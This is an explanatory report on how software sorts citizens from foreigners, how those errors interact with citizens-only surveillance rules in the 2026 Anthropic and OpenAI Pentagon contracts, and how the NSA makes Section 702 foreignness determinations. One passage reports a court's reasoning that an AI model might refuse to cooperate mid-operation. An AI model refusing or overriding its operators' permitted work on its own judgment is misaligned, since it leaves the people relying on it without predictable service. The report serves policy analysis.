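# How automated systems decide who is a citizen and who is a foreigner, and what their errors do to rules that protect only citizens

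## Who is protected, and what a machine can know about it

Countries commonly hold their police, armies and intelligence agencies to stricter rules when they act against the country's own citizens. A citizens-only rule, the simplest kind, forbids doing something to a state's citizens, or to a slightly wider class, but not to anyone else. American law on foreign-intelligence surveillance contains such rules, and so do some of the terms on which AI companies supply the Pentagon.

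A rule that protects only citizens is mostly a matter of paperwork when it is applied to one person at a time, because an official can ask to see a passport. An agency that collects millions of messages cannot ask for passports, and a state that wants to check every name on its voter list would rather not ask every voter for one. Software has to sort citizens from foreigners using whatever evidence is available. Assessing how well it does this first requires knowing which people the rule covers and what information a computer could have about them.

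### The legal categories

A citizen of the United States is a full legal member of the country, usually through birth there, birth abroad to an American parent, or naturalisation, the process by which a foreigner becomes a citizen. "US national" is a slightly wider term. The immigration statute quoted on the U.S. Department of State's *Dual Nationality* page defines it to include all citizens and anyone else who owes permanent allegiance to the United States. Few people are nationals without being citizens. The U.S. Department of State's *Certificates of Non Citizen Nationality* page lists people born in American Samoa or on Swains Island, some of their children born elsewhere, and certain inhabitants of the Northern Mariana Islands who chose the status over citizenship. The Social Security Administration's *United States Nationals* (2022), a staff manual entry, omits the Mariana Islanders.

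Everyone else is legally a foreigner, but foreigners' circumstances differ widely. A lawful permanent resident, or green-card holder, may live in the country indefinitely. A visa holder may visit, study or work there for a limited time. An undocumented resident lives there without permission. A stateless person is someone no country recognises as its national. Statelessness does not determine whether a person may stay, so a stateless person may also be a permanent resident, a visa holder or undocumented.

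Surveillance law draws its line through the middle of the foreigners. U.S. Congress, in the *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978*, usually shortened to FISA, defined a "United States person" as any of the following:

- a citizen of the United States;
- a foreigner lawfully admitted for permanent residence;
- an unincorporated association with a "substantial number" of members who are citizens or permanent residents;
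- a corporation incorporated in the United States.

The definition excludes any company or association that is a foreign government, a foreign faction without substantial American membership, or a body that a foreign government openly acknowledges directing and controlling. It does not mention non-citizen nationals, so a literal reading leaves out an American Samoan who holds a US passport and has never needed a green card. Agencies may not read it that literally.

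Other rules apply the same phrase to different people. A sanctions regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *United States person; U.S. person*, adds "any person in the United States" to the list. Export-control law instead defines a "foreign person", which expressly includes people on study and work visas, according to the University of Washington's *Foreign Person* page. A doctoral student on a visa in Seattle is therefore a U.S. person under the sanctions rule, a foreign person under the export rule, and not a U.S. person under FISA. "Americans", the word companies and politicians prefer, appears in none of these definitions, and the entries for it below give only what an ordinary reader would probably take it to mean.

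| | "Citizens" | "Americans" | "U.S. persons" (FISA) | "People in the United States" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen, including a dual national | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only while there |
| National but not citizen | No | Probably | Not named | Only while there |
| Lawful permanent resident | No | Unclear | Yes | Only while there |
| Visa holder | No | Probably not | No | Only while there |
| Undocumented resident | No | Unclear | No | Only while there |
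| Stateless person | No | Unclear | Only with permanent residence | Only while there |

The test in the last column is where a person is, so it protects a tourist in Miami but not a citizen who has flown to Madrid. FISA uses both kinds of test. One clause of its definition of electronic surveillance covers wire communications to or from "a person in the United States" if the interception also happens there, regardless of that person's nationality.

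Dual nationals share a row with other citizens because American law makes no distinction between them. According to the U.S. Department of State, a citizen need not choose between two nationalities, may naturalise in another country without risking US citizenship, and may travel on the foreign passport anywhere except into and out of the United States. Many people never chose their second nationality. The Social Security Administration (2024) gives its staff the example of a child who was born in West Germany to American parents and was a citizen of both countries. An archived part of the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Affairs Manual* says that a new American's former country may still consider that person its citizen after the oath.

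Dual nationals are hard for a machine to classify. A dual national may have a foreign birthplace, a second passport, relatives abroad and a habit of writing to them in another language. All of this evidence is accurate, but it wrongly suggests that the person is not a citizen. A system that assumes a citizen of Germany cannot also be a citizen of the United States makes a legal error, regardless of its data.

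### Why nobody can observe citizenship

Citizenship is a legal conclusion, not a physical fact like height or location. It depends on events that may be decades old, such as where a person was born, who their parents were, or whether they later took an oath. *Jus Algoritmi* (Cheney-Lippold, 2016) describes the difficulty of establishing it in terms of the two old principles of citizenship, *jus soli* (by birthplace) and *jus sanguinis* (by parentage). Birth certificates and passports derive from one or the other, but people carry no such papers online. An IP address, the number that routes data to a device, has no connection with where its user was born or to whom, and several people may share one account.

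The law that determines citizenship can also change. According to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump's Citizenship Crackdown Put American-Born Babies at Risk of Deportation* (2026), a tabloid account of a court ruling, President Trump signed an order in August 2026 to deny citizenship to some children born in the country, including some born through commercial surrogacy. A judge blocked the order on 25 November. If it had stood, an American birth certificate would no longer have been enough to prove citizenship for the children it covered.

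The federal government has never kept a dedicated register of citizens. The states record births, but for a long time their records were patchy. A professor's comment to the federal Election Assistance Commission, hosted by the ACLU (2025), describes a wartime rule that required workers in plants supplying the army to prove their citizenship. The government soon dropped the rule because 43 million working-age Americans had no proof of birth on American soil. Naturalised citizens were the most likely to have documents proving their citizenship.

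The gap is partly deliberate. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounted the history in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026). Proposals in the 1960s for a federal data centre caused a public outcry, and Congress responded with the Privacy Act of 1974. When Congress added rules on matching computer files in 1988, it specified that the rules gave nobody authority to set up a national data bank merging other agencies' records. The Identity Project (2025), an advocacy group, goes further and argues that no statute requires any agency to keep a registry of citizens.

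The Department of Homeland Security checks people's status with a system called SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements). According to the department's notice of October 2025, quoted by the Fair Elections Center (2025), SAVE had until that year confirmed citizenship only from records of naturalised citizens and some people who acquired citizenship through a parent. It did not cover native-born citizens, who are most of the population. The Social Security Administration has files on nearly everybody. More than 500 million people have ever applied for a Social Security number, according to CBPP, a research group in Washington, which is well above the country's living population. But the Social Security Administration has said, in a statement also quoted by the Fair Elections Center, that its records "do not provide definitive information about an individual's citizenship status."

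Since May 2025, Homeland Security has tried to close the gap by connecting SAVE to the Social Security file. It advertised the result as "a single, reliable source" for checking citizenship nationwide, the Institute for Responsive Government (2025) reported. Judge Sooknanan struck down the expansion in June 2026, finding that the agencies knew the citizenship data was unreliable. Reichmann reported in *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms* that on 25 September the Supreme Court let the system run while the appeal continues, and that the Court thought the government was likely to win on the law.

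A separate presidential order of March 2026 came closer to a true register. It called for lists of all voting-age citizens in every state, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Trump administration swiftly moves ahead on plans to restrict voting by mail* (2026). By August an appeals court had kept the order blocked in the 23 states that sued, according to the Financial Express' *US court rules against Trump's 'citizenship list' for voters*. Even if the courts allow all of it, the existing system is a search across files that other offices built for pensions and immigration cases. This is weaker than a register because nobody has had the job of keeping the citizenship information in those files accurate.

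### Looking people up, and guessing

A computer can decide a person's status in two ways. It can look the person up by matching a name, birth date or number to a government file and reading what the file contains. If it has no file, or cannot tell which file is the person's, it can infer the status from proxies, which are traits that tend to go along with being a citizen or a foreigner. Proxies include where someone connects from and their language, name, face and contacts.

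Lookups most often go wrong because the record is out of date. When a foreigner comes to work and gets a Social Security number, the Social Security Administration records that the worker is not a citizen. If the worker naturalises ten years later, that record may not be updated. The agency's inspector general described such people in a 2006 report, which MALDEF (2025), a Latino civil-rights organisation, cites in arguing against using the file to check voters. Other records are missing. The agency acknowledged in 2023 that it does not hold citizenship data for every number holder, according to The Korea Daily's *Trump Used Social Security Data to Build Immigration Tracking System*. Some records do not match because a woman took her husband's name or a clerk mistyped a digit.

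These failures affect some citizens more than others. Campaign Legal Center's *What Is the SAVE System?* reports a warning from state election chiefs that older Americans, naturalised citizens and voters who changed their names, such as married women, risk being labelled non-citizens by SAVE. The Center is suing over the system, but the warning is what one would expect from how the records were created. A citizen can at least contest the result of a lookup by bringing a naturalisation certificate, and a clerk can correct the entry.

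With proxies, there may be no entry to correct, because they measure something other than citizenship. An IP address shows at best roughly where a device is, so it reflects residence and travel. A surname or a face reflects ancestry, language mostly reflects upbringing, and an address book reflects family and work. Each correlates with citizenship to some degree, but each can make a citizen look foreign in the cases where protection matters most, such as a naturalised nurse in Houston who phones her mother in Spanish every evening, or a retired teacher from Ohio who now lives in Lisbon. Proxies can also make a foreigner look like a citizen, such as a British student in Boston who writes English, has American friends and connects from an American campus.

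Cheney-Lippold describes *Citizen Ex*, a browser extension and artwork by James Bridle that computes a person's "citizenship" from the locations of their computer and the websites it visits. After one request from Michigan to Google, the user counts as 100 percent American. After a second, to the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, the user counts as 75 percent American and 25 percent German.

A real system would be less crude, but adding more data of the same kind would not fix the fault. From a perfect record of where someone has been for a year, a system could infer with great confidence where that person lives, but not their citizenship. More data helps only to the extent that residence and citizenship coincide in the group being examined, and that differs a lot between, say, callers in rural Nebraska and people who telephone abroad every week.

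### Terms for the errors

Suppose a system examines 1,000 people in order to apply a citizens-only rule. In truth 900 are citizens and 100 are foreigners, and the system sorts them like this:

| | Labelled citizen | Labelled foreign |
|---|---|---|
| 900 citizens | 855 | 45 |
| 100 foreigners | 10 | 90 |

The base rate is the share of protected people among all those the system examines, here 90 percent. The 45 citizens labelled foreign are exclusion errors, and they lose a protection they are entitled to under the rule. The 10 foreigners labelled citizens are inclusion errors, and they gain a protection they are not entitled to. Precision is the share of people labelled foreign who really are foreign. The system labelled 135 people foreign and was right about 90 of them, so its precision is only two thirds, even though it labelled 95 percent of citizens correctly in the same run.

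Many systems produce a degree of confidence that someone is foreign, and the operator picks a threshold, the level at which the system stops treating a person as protected. If the table came from a threshold of 70 out of 100, raising it to 90 would return some of the 45 citizens to the protected side, and probably some of the 90 foreigners too. No threshold is neutral, because each one determines how many citizens the operator will expose in order to reach one more foreigner.

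When the system has found nothing useful about a person, it assigns a default status. Say there were 25 such people among the 1,000, of whom 20 were citizens, and the system called all of them foreign. Those 20 would make up nearly half of its exclusion errors, though it had no evidence against them. If the default had been citizen, they would have kept their protection, but the system would have made 5 more inclusion errors. A single sentence in a manual can set the default. Under the National Security Agency's 2009 procedures, which Cheney-Lippold quotes from leaked copies, a person known to be in the United States was presumed to be a U.S. person, and anyone abroad or "whose location is unknown" was presumed not to be.

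## AI contracts that protect only Americans: the Pentagon dispute of 2026

In the winter of 2025–26, two American AI companies negotiated with the Pentagon over rules that protect only citizens. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to give up one such rule and lost its contracts. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, agreed to a weaker rule and strengthened it three days later. The published wording specifies who is protected but does not explain how to identify them, so an analyst looking at an unfamiliar email address would need another way to determine whether its owner is protected.

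### Anthropic's refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms came to allow some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Neither side disputed most of the history in the order.

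In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. It told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI.

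Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued the point by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research. He wrote that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic also thought that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended," and OpenAI's later wording is weakest on accidents of this kind.

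Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei (2026) refused publicly on the 26th in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but not for "mass domestic surveillance". For example, he wrote, the law still lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life.

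On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

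### OpenAI's agreement and its amendment

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the ban and published parts of it the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "no use of OpenAI technology for mass domestic surveillance" among the company's red lines. The contract language it quotes is narrower. The contract allows the department to use the system for "all lawful purposes" but requires any handling of private information in intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA and several other authorities. It also rules out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities."

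Employees and customers objected within days. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians* reported that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, conceded that the original language had left "legitimate questions unanswered", particularly about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance. On 2 March OpenAI announced an addition. Its main sentence states that, "consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals." The next sentence explains that the department understands this ban to cover "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring of U.S. persons or nationals", including by buying or using commercially acquired personal data.

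OpenAI also reported an assurance that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services. The assurance matters because the NSA sorts Americans from foreigners on a very large scale, but it is not in the contract language that OpenAI quoted. OpenAI's page says that serving those agencies would take "a new agreement", while its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it would take "a follow-on modification to our contract", according to Townhall. A modification sounds easier to get than a new agreement.

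### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them in public. She also wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier.

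The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on the other statute. In April it declined to suspend the designation. In its order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026), the court identified Anthropic's refusal to authorise mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare as the impetus for Hegseth's decision. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Steptoe's commentary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that this statute does not require a supplier to have hostile intentions, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a model would refuse to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the statute did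 require malice.

Both rulings can stand for now because the San Francisco injunction stops the government from enforcing the wider ban, while the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of its own supply chain, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. But the courts disagree about motive. The Washington majority found that Anthropic's rejection of a contract term prompted the designation, and that its public advocacy played no part.

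Neither case is over. The government's appeal in the California case was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse (*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the Washington case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to a blog's account of the interview (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*).

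Both lawsuits are about how the government may treat a supplier. Neither depends on who counts as an American, so the only guide to what the surveillance terms mean is their wording.

### Whom each text covers

Anthropic's restriction has been worded in several ways that protect different people. The court order refers to mass surveillance of "Americans", a word with no legal definition. Amodei's public statement refers to "mass domestic surveillance", which may depend on where people are rather than on their status. The worry about Claude collecting too much concerned "U.S. persons", the FISA category that includes green-card holders. Anthropic probably meant roughly the same people each time, but a contract officer would still need to know which wording applies.

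The Pentagon's "all lawful uses" wording adds no protection for any group beyond what existing law provides. Some of those legal protections depend on whether a person is a citizen or permanent resident, and others depend on where the person is.

OpenAI used "U.S. persons" from the start. It hasn't published a definition, but the contract cites FISA, so FISA's definition is the natural one to apply. The March amendment added "and nationals", which covers the American Samoans whom FISA's definition leaves out. The Decoder paraphrased the amendment as protecting "US citizens", which makes the protected group sound smaller than it is by omitting permanent residents.

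Of OpenAI's two surveillance bans, only the March one is limited to "domestic" surveillance. This ordinarily means surveillance inside the United States, so the ban would not cover an American living in Berlin. But the explanatory sentence omits that word and refers to deliberate monitoring of U.S. persons or nationals, wherever they are. A lawyer for the American would argue that the explanation shows how broadly the department reads the ban. The department's lawyer could answer that an explanation of a ban on domestic surveillance cannot extend it to Germany. Both arguments are reasonable, and nothing OpenAI has published settles which is right.

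The opening words "consistent with applicable laws" are also ambiguous. They may mean that the ban fits with existing law, or that it prohibits only what existing law already prohibits, in which case it would add very little to "all lawful purposes".

### Purchased and public data

Amodei had pointed to purchased data as a gap, and OpenAI's February text left it open. That text covered only "private information", which did not prevent the use of personal data bought from brokers, according to an Axios report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). The March explanation closes much of the gap by naming commercially acquired data. If an analyst buys a phone's location history to follow a woman the analyst knows is American, the purchase falls under the ban.

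Free public data, such as social media posts and court records, is probably covered even though it is not "commercially acquired", since the explanation applies to deliberate tracking in general and mentions purchases only as an example. The February text probably does not cover it, because a public post is hard to call private information. Anthropic's restriction, as the court summarised it, does not distinguish between kinds of data.

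### What "intentionally" does to mistakes

Suppose an analyst asks an OpenAI model to map the contacts of an account that she believes belongs to a Syrian in Damascus. It actually belongs to a naturalised American from Detroit, who has come home from visiting his parents but still writes in Arabic through a Syrian email provider. The analyst chose to monitor this account without intending to monitor an American.

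She has breached the March ban if it requires only that she meant to watch this man, since he is a U.S. person. If she must also have meant to watch a U.S. person, she has not breached it, and the ban permits every exclusion error made in good faith. The second reading seems more natural, because it is hard to monitor a U.S. person deliberately without knowing that he is one. FISA has a similar limit in one clause of its definition of electronic surveillance, which protects only a "particular, known United States person" whom the government is "intentionally targeting".

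On that reading, the worse an agency is at recognising Americans, the less of its surveillance of them is intentional, and the less of it the contract prohibits. An office that never checks nationality would be less likely to breach the clause than one that checks carefully and then continues to monitor people it has identified as American. The published clauses do not require an agency to check, though other laws may, and a court might treat deliberate ignorance as a form of intention.

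If the analyst later learns that the man is American, any further surveillance of him counts as intentional, so she has to stop. The published language does not cover what she has already collected.

When nobody knows who owns an account, nobody has the belief about the owner's status that intention requires. Whether the ban applies then depends on a default from outside the contract, in practice the government's own presumptions about unknown people.

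Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* identified a related difficulty with large datasets, which is what happens to Americans whose data an agency collects incidentally. Suppose that, to find a foreign agent, the Pentagon buys location records for every phone that passed through Istanbul airport in a month, and thousands of the phones belong to American tourists. The department did not buy the records to track the tourists, so the purchase is probably not "deliberate" tracking of U.S. persons. If an analyst later searches the records for a tourist she knows is American, the tracking becomes deliberate.

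Unlike the March language, the February ban on "unconstrained monitoring" does not mention intention, so an honest mistake about the man from Detroit would be no excuse. But it forbids only monitoring that has no constraints, and almost any rule an agency follows, such as a requirement to record a foreign-intelligence purpose, could count as a constraint. OpenAI described the March language as an addition, so both bans presumably apply, but only the weaker February ban would protect an American whom the analyst mistakes for a foreigner.

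Anthropic's restriction applied only to mass surveillance, so it would not cover the monitoring of one American misidentified as a foreigner. If a program mislabelled a hundred thousand Americans, watching them might count as mass surveillance, whatever its operators intended. The word "mass" is therefore a better safeguard than "intentionally" against systematic error, but a worse one for any single person.

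### Who decides a person's status

Under Anthropic's terms, the government user decided. Judge Lin found that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce the policy by technical means. The government version of Claude recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to them. The company would probably have learned of a breach only if somebody told it.

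OpenAI claims more control because its models run in the cloud rather than on the Pentagon's own devices, which the company says lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It relies partly on classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden requests, and partly on its own engineers with security clearances. These measures could catch an analyst who writes that her target is an American. They would do much less to protect the man from Detroit, because the classifier would receive the same wrong description as the analyst and would probably have no independent way to check it.

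None of the published clauses makes the model, the company or the department responsible for determining a person's status. By default, the analyst decides, following her own agency's rules. The contract therefore relies on the government, whose actions it is meant to limit, to identify the people it protects.

### Four people

The table applies each text to four people. "Covered" means that the text protects the person, but only against the kind of use it forbids, such as mass surveillance or unconstrained monitoring.

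| | Anthropic's restriction | "All lawful uses" | OpenAI, February | OpenAI, March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent resident in Chicago | Probably covered | Has the legal rights of a U.S. person | Covered | Covered if the user knows her status |
| Dual national in Berlin | Covered as an "American"; doubtful if the surveillance must be "domestic" | Has the legal rights of a U.S. person | Covered | Doubtful because of "domestic", and only if the user knows |
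| Undocumented resident in Houston | Only if "domestic" refers to place | Has only rights that do not depend on status | Not covered | Not covered |
| Unidentified account | Unclear | Depends on the government's default | Covered if the owner proves to be a U.S. person | Not covered until the user believes the owner is one |

OpenAI's wording protects the permanent resident best, because "U.S. persons" plainly includes her and "Americans" may not. But a user who knows that she holds an Indian passport, and assumes that the contract protects only citizens, could still wrongly conclude that he may monitor her.

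The dual national in Berlin has a German passport and a German telephone number, so an analyst will probably take her for a foreigner. The March ban then does not protect her, because the surveillance may not be "domestic" and, given the analyst's mistake, is not "intentional" surveillance of an American.

OpenAI's bans do not protect the undocumented resident, even when his status is correctly identified. They would cover him if "U.S. person" included anyone in the United States, as it does in sanctions rules, but nothing suggests that the parties intended that definition. He does benefit from another sentence in the February text, which applies regardless of nationality and bars domestic law-enforcement use except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act (which limits the military's role in policing) and other laws.

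February's wording is better in principle than March's for the unidentified account, because its coverage depends on who the owner really is rather than on what the user believes. The difference may be small in practice, since someone would have to identify the owner before anyone could complain of a breach.

### Objections and replies

The Pentagon argues that Congress and the courts have already set the limits on surveillance, and that a supplier should not add its own. In a memorandum of 2 March, which Judge Lin quoted, Michael objected to terms that "would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law." Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended that view for the America First Policy Institute, a policy group. He argued that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier which keeps control over lawful military uses creates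 operational uncertainty. Amodei replied that the law has not caught up with what AI can do, and cited the purchase of Americans' records without a warrant as proof. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. His point about the law seems right for purchased data, but it does not answer the practical complaint that soldiers need to know in advance what their software will do. An undefined word like "Americans" makes that complaint stronger.

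OpenAI held that its contract could allow the Pentagon "all lawful purposes" and still protect the public. The department had told the company that it considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it, and OpenAI said its contract made that explicit. But if the law already forbade everything people feared, OpenAI would not have needed to add terms on purchased data in March. Brown's concession about legal surveillance comes close to granting Amodei's point.

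Critics also asked what happens if the law changes. OpenAI answered that its contract refers to the surveillance laws "as they exist today", so a later, looser law would not loosen the contract. The published surveillance clauses refer to "applicable" laws, which ordinarily means the laws in force at the time, and do not fix the version of those laws. OpenAI's excerpts specify a dated version of only one authority, a directive on autonomous weapons. The wording OpenAI described may be in a part of the contract it has not published.

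*Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), by the digital-rights group EFF, welcomed neither company's contract as a solution. It made the broader objection that people's exposure to surveillance should not depend on closed-door negotiations between the military and an AI company, and it blamed Congress for failing to pass safeguards. Brown had similarly argued in March that people's safety should not depend on whether AI companies and spy agencies are trustworthy. A contract clause also lasts only as long as both parties want it, and the Pentagon found a second supplier on the day it dropped the first. A supporter of the contracts can still reply that a flawed clause is better than none until Congress acts.

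Other critics object to the line between Americans and foreigners itself. OpenAI's surveillance bans do not protect foreigners abroad, and Amodei expressly supported lawful foreign intelligence. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a related point when she called "everyday people and civilians in conflict zones" the biggest losers, TechRadar reported, though she was talking about secrecy over military AI in war, not about surveillance. The objection to the surveillance terms would be that being watched harms a shopkeeper in Aleppo as much as one in Ohio, and that the shopkeeper in Aleppo cannot vote against the people watching him. The usual reply is that intelligence agencies exist to learn about foreign threats, and that a government that spies on its own people can use what it learns to stay in power. That is a good reason for stricter limits at home, but it does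 not justify having no limits abroad. A rule that protected everyone would also spare the agency from working out who is American.

### What is not public

OpenAI has published only excerpts of the contract. The unpublished parts could define "U.S. persons" or contain exceptions that narrow the March ban. The company has not explained how its classifiers treat a target of unknown nationality, or what its engineers should do when they disagree with an analyst about such a target. Its page shows no amendment after 2 March.

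Other laboratories' terms with the Pentagon are even harder to assess. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised the same concerns, and his January order would put "any lawful use" into their contracts. OpenAI asked the department to offer every laboratory the terms it had obtained, but its announcement does not list any that accepted.

Even Anthropic's position is no longer entirely clear. Judge Lin's order cites news reports that the NSA began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, around mid-April, about six weeks after Hegseth signed the designation. The order does not describe the surveillance terms, if any, that came with the deployment.

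## The NSA's reported 51 percent standard and the procedure behind it

The Pentagon's AI contracts leave government analysts to work out who is American. Analysts at the National Security Agency have done this since 2008 under Section 702 of FISA, and leaks and official reports have revealed much of their method. Section 702 lets the government compel American communications companies to help it collect phone calls, emails and other messages, and no court approves the individual targets. A target must not be a U.S. person, and the NSA must reasonably believe that the target is outside the United States. The agency calls its decision that someone meets both conditions a foreignness determination.

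### The report of 51 percent

On 7 June 2013 the journalists Barton Gellman and Laura Poitras revealed PRISM, the part of Section 702 surveillance that obtains data from internet companies such as Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. They wrote, in an article included on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *The Washington Post, by The Washington Post*, that analysts keyed in selectors (the addresses or numbers through which the NSA collects a person's communications) meant to produce "at least 51 percent confidence" in a target's foreignness. They called this "not a very stringent test."

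Gellman and Poitras did not name the document that gave the 51 percent figure. They had a 41-slide presentation for senior analysts, dated April 2013, and other material that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. They cited training materials only for their next sentence. According to those materials, new analysts were to submit quarterly reports of any accidental collection of American content, but "it's nothing to worry about."

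Three weeks later, The Washington Post published notes on some of the slides in *NSA slides explain the PRISM data-collection program* (2013). According to one note, a supervisor had to endorse the analyst's "reasonable belief," defined as 51 percent confidence, that the target was a foreign national and overseas at the time. The note puts only "reasonable belief" in quotation marks, so the 51 percent definition may be the newspaper's paraphrase. The evidence for the number is therefore two statements by one newspaper, neither of which quotes an NSA document for it.

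The note also uses the term "foreign national" loosely. A green-card holder on holiday in Lyon is a foreign national overseas, and so is a dual French and American citizen there, but both are U.S. persons, whom the statute forbids the NSA to target intentionally. The newspaper probably used the term as shorthand. If analysts did the same, they would have made mistakes about these people.

### The government's denial

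The *DNI Statement on Activities Authorized Under Section 702 of FISA* (2013), the first official reply, came almost at once. In it, the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, complained of "numerous inaccuracies" in the press reports and stressed that the government could not use Section 702 to target U.S. persons intentionally. Gellman and Poitras noted that he did not identify any of the inaccuracies.

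In March 2014, the NSA's general counsel, Rajesh De, specifically denied the 51 percent standard in testimony before the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency. The Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) repeats the government's position that the determination "is not a '51% to 49% test,'" and adds that the Board's own review confirmed it. Analysts must consider the totality of the circumstances and may not ignore contrary information. If some evidence suggests that the target is American, the analyst must resolve the conflict before collecting anything, and cannot simply go with the stronger evidence.

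The Board also wrote that the standard is not probable cause, which police generally need for a search warrant. Its denial of a 51-to-49 test suggests that the NSA is stricter than the newspaper reported, but the remark about probable cause suggests that the agency is less strict than a judge would be. The Board gave no figure and referred instead to a "common understanding" of what evidence is enough, which NSA staff had developed over the years with overseers from the Justice Department and the intelligence director's office.

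The Board's report is better evidence of the official rule than the newspaper's sentence, because the Board's staff received classified briefings on how the programme worked and the report explains the rule at length. But that explanation deals mainly with conflicting evidence. Often an analyst has only a few facts, all suggesting a foreigner, and the Board did not explain how sure the analyst must be in that case. The report does not rule out treating a bare likelihood as enough when no evidence points the other way.

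There is also some evidence that analysts did not always follow the rule. A later Washington Post story, quoted on the civil-liberties site Privacy SOS, described analysts who, when they really wanted access to an account, gave reasons for believing its user was foreign that "sometimes stretch legal rules or well-known technical facts to the breaking point." The Board found no intentional abuse of the programme. Both accounts could be right, since an analyst may sincerely believe a stretched rationale.

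### From lead to purge

The Board described each stage of the procedure as it stood in 2014. It begins with a lead, which is information that a particular person may have or receive foreign intelligence of a type listed in the government's annual certifications. Leads come from informants, intercepted messages or law enforcement. In the certifications, the attorney general and the intelligence director set out what the programme may collect, such as information about international terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the certifications and the accompanying procedures but does not see a list of targets. The CIA and FBI can nominate people, but only the NSA can start collection.

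The analyst then needs a selector that the person uses, such as an email address. A name alone is not enough, because companies retrieve communications by account or number.

The lead may state where the person is and whether the person is American, or the analyst may have to infer this. Either way, the analyst may not rely on the lead alone and must do further checks. The amount of research required depends on the target. A new address for a man the NSA has followed for years may need little, while a stranger needs much more. The government calls this duty "due diligence" and must report to the court if an analyst neglects it. OpenAI's published contract clauses contain no such duty.

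After the checks, the analyst makes the foreignness determination and decides whether the selector will probably yield foreign intelligence. For the second decision, the analyst must identify the foreign power or territory concerned.

Analysts recorded both decisions, but they documented the target's location in more detail than the target's status. For location, the procedures required citations to specific documents and communications, and analysts normally added a narrative explaining them. For status, NSA policy required analysts to record their conclusion that the target was not a U.S. person, but they did not separately document the basis for it. The Board explained that this conclusion generally rested on the same information as the location decision, so evidence that someone was in Lyon usually also served as the evidence that she was not American.

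Two senior analysts with extra training must then review every part of the request before it can be approved, and both must approve it. They may ask for more information, but they can test reasoning only if someone has written it down, and on citizenship the file might contain only the conclusion. For some PRISM requests, the FBI also checks its own information, which may reveal that a target is American.

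The NSA then sends the selector to one or more companies, and collection starts. Officials from the Justice Department and the intelligence director's office review the decision afterwards. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, cites an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025, so the agency has to run this largely manual process at a very large scale.

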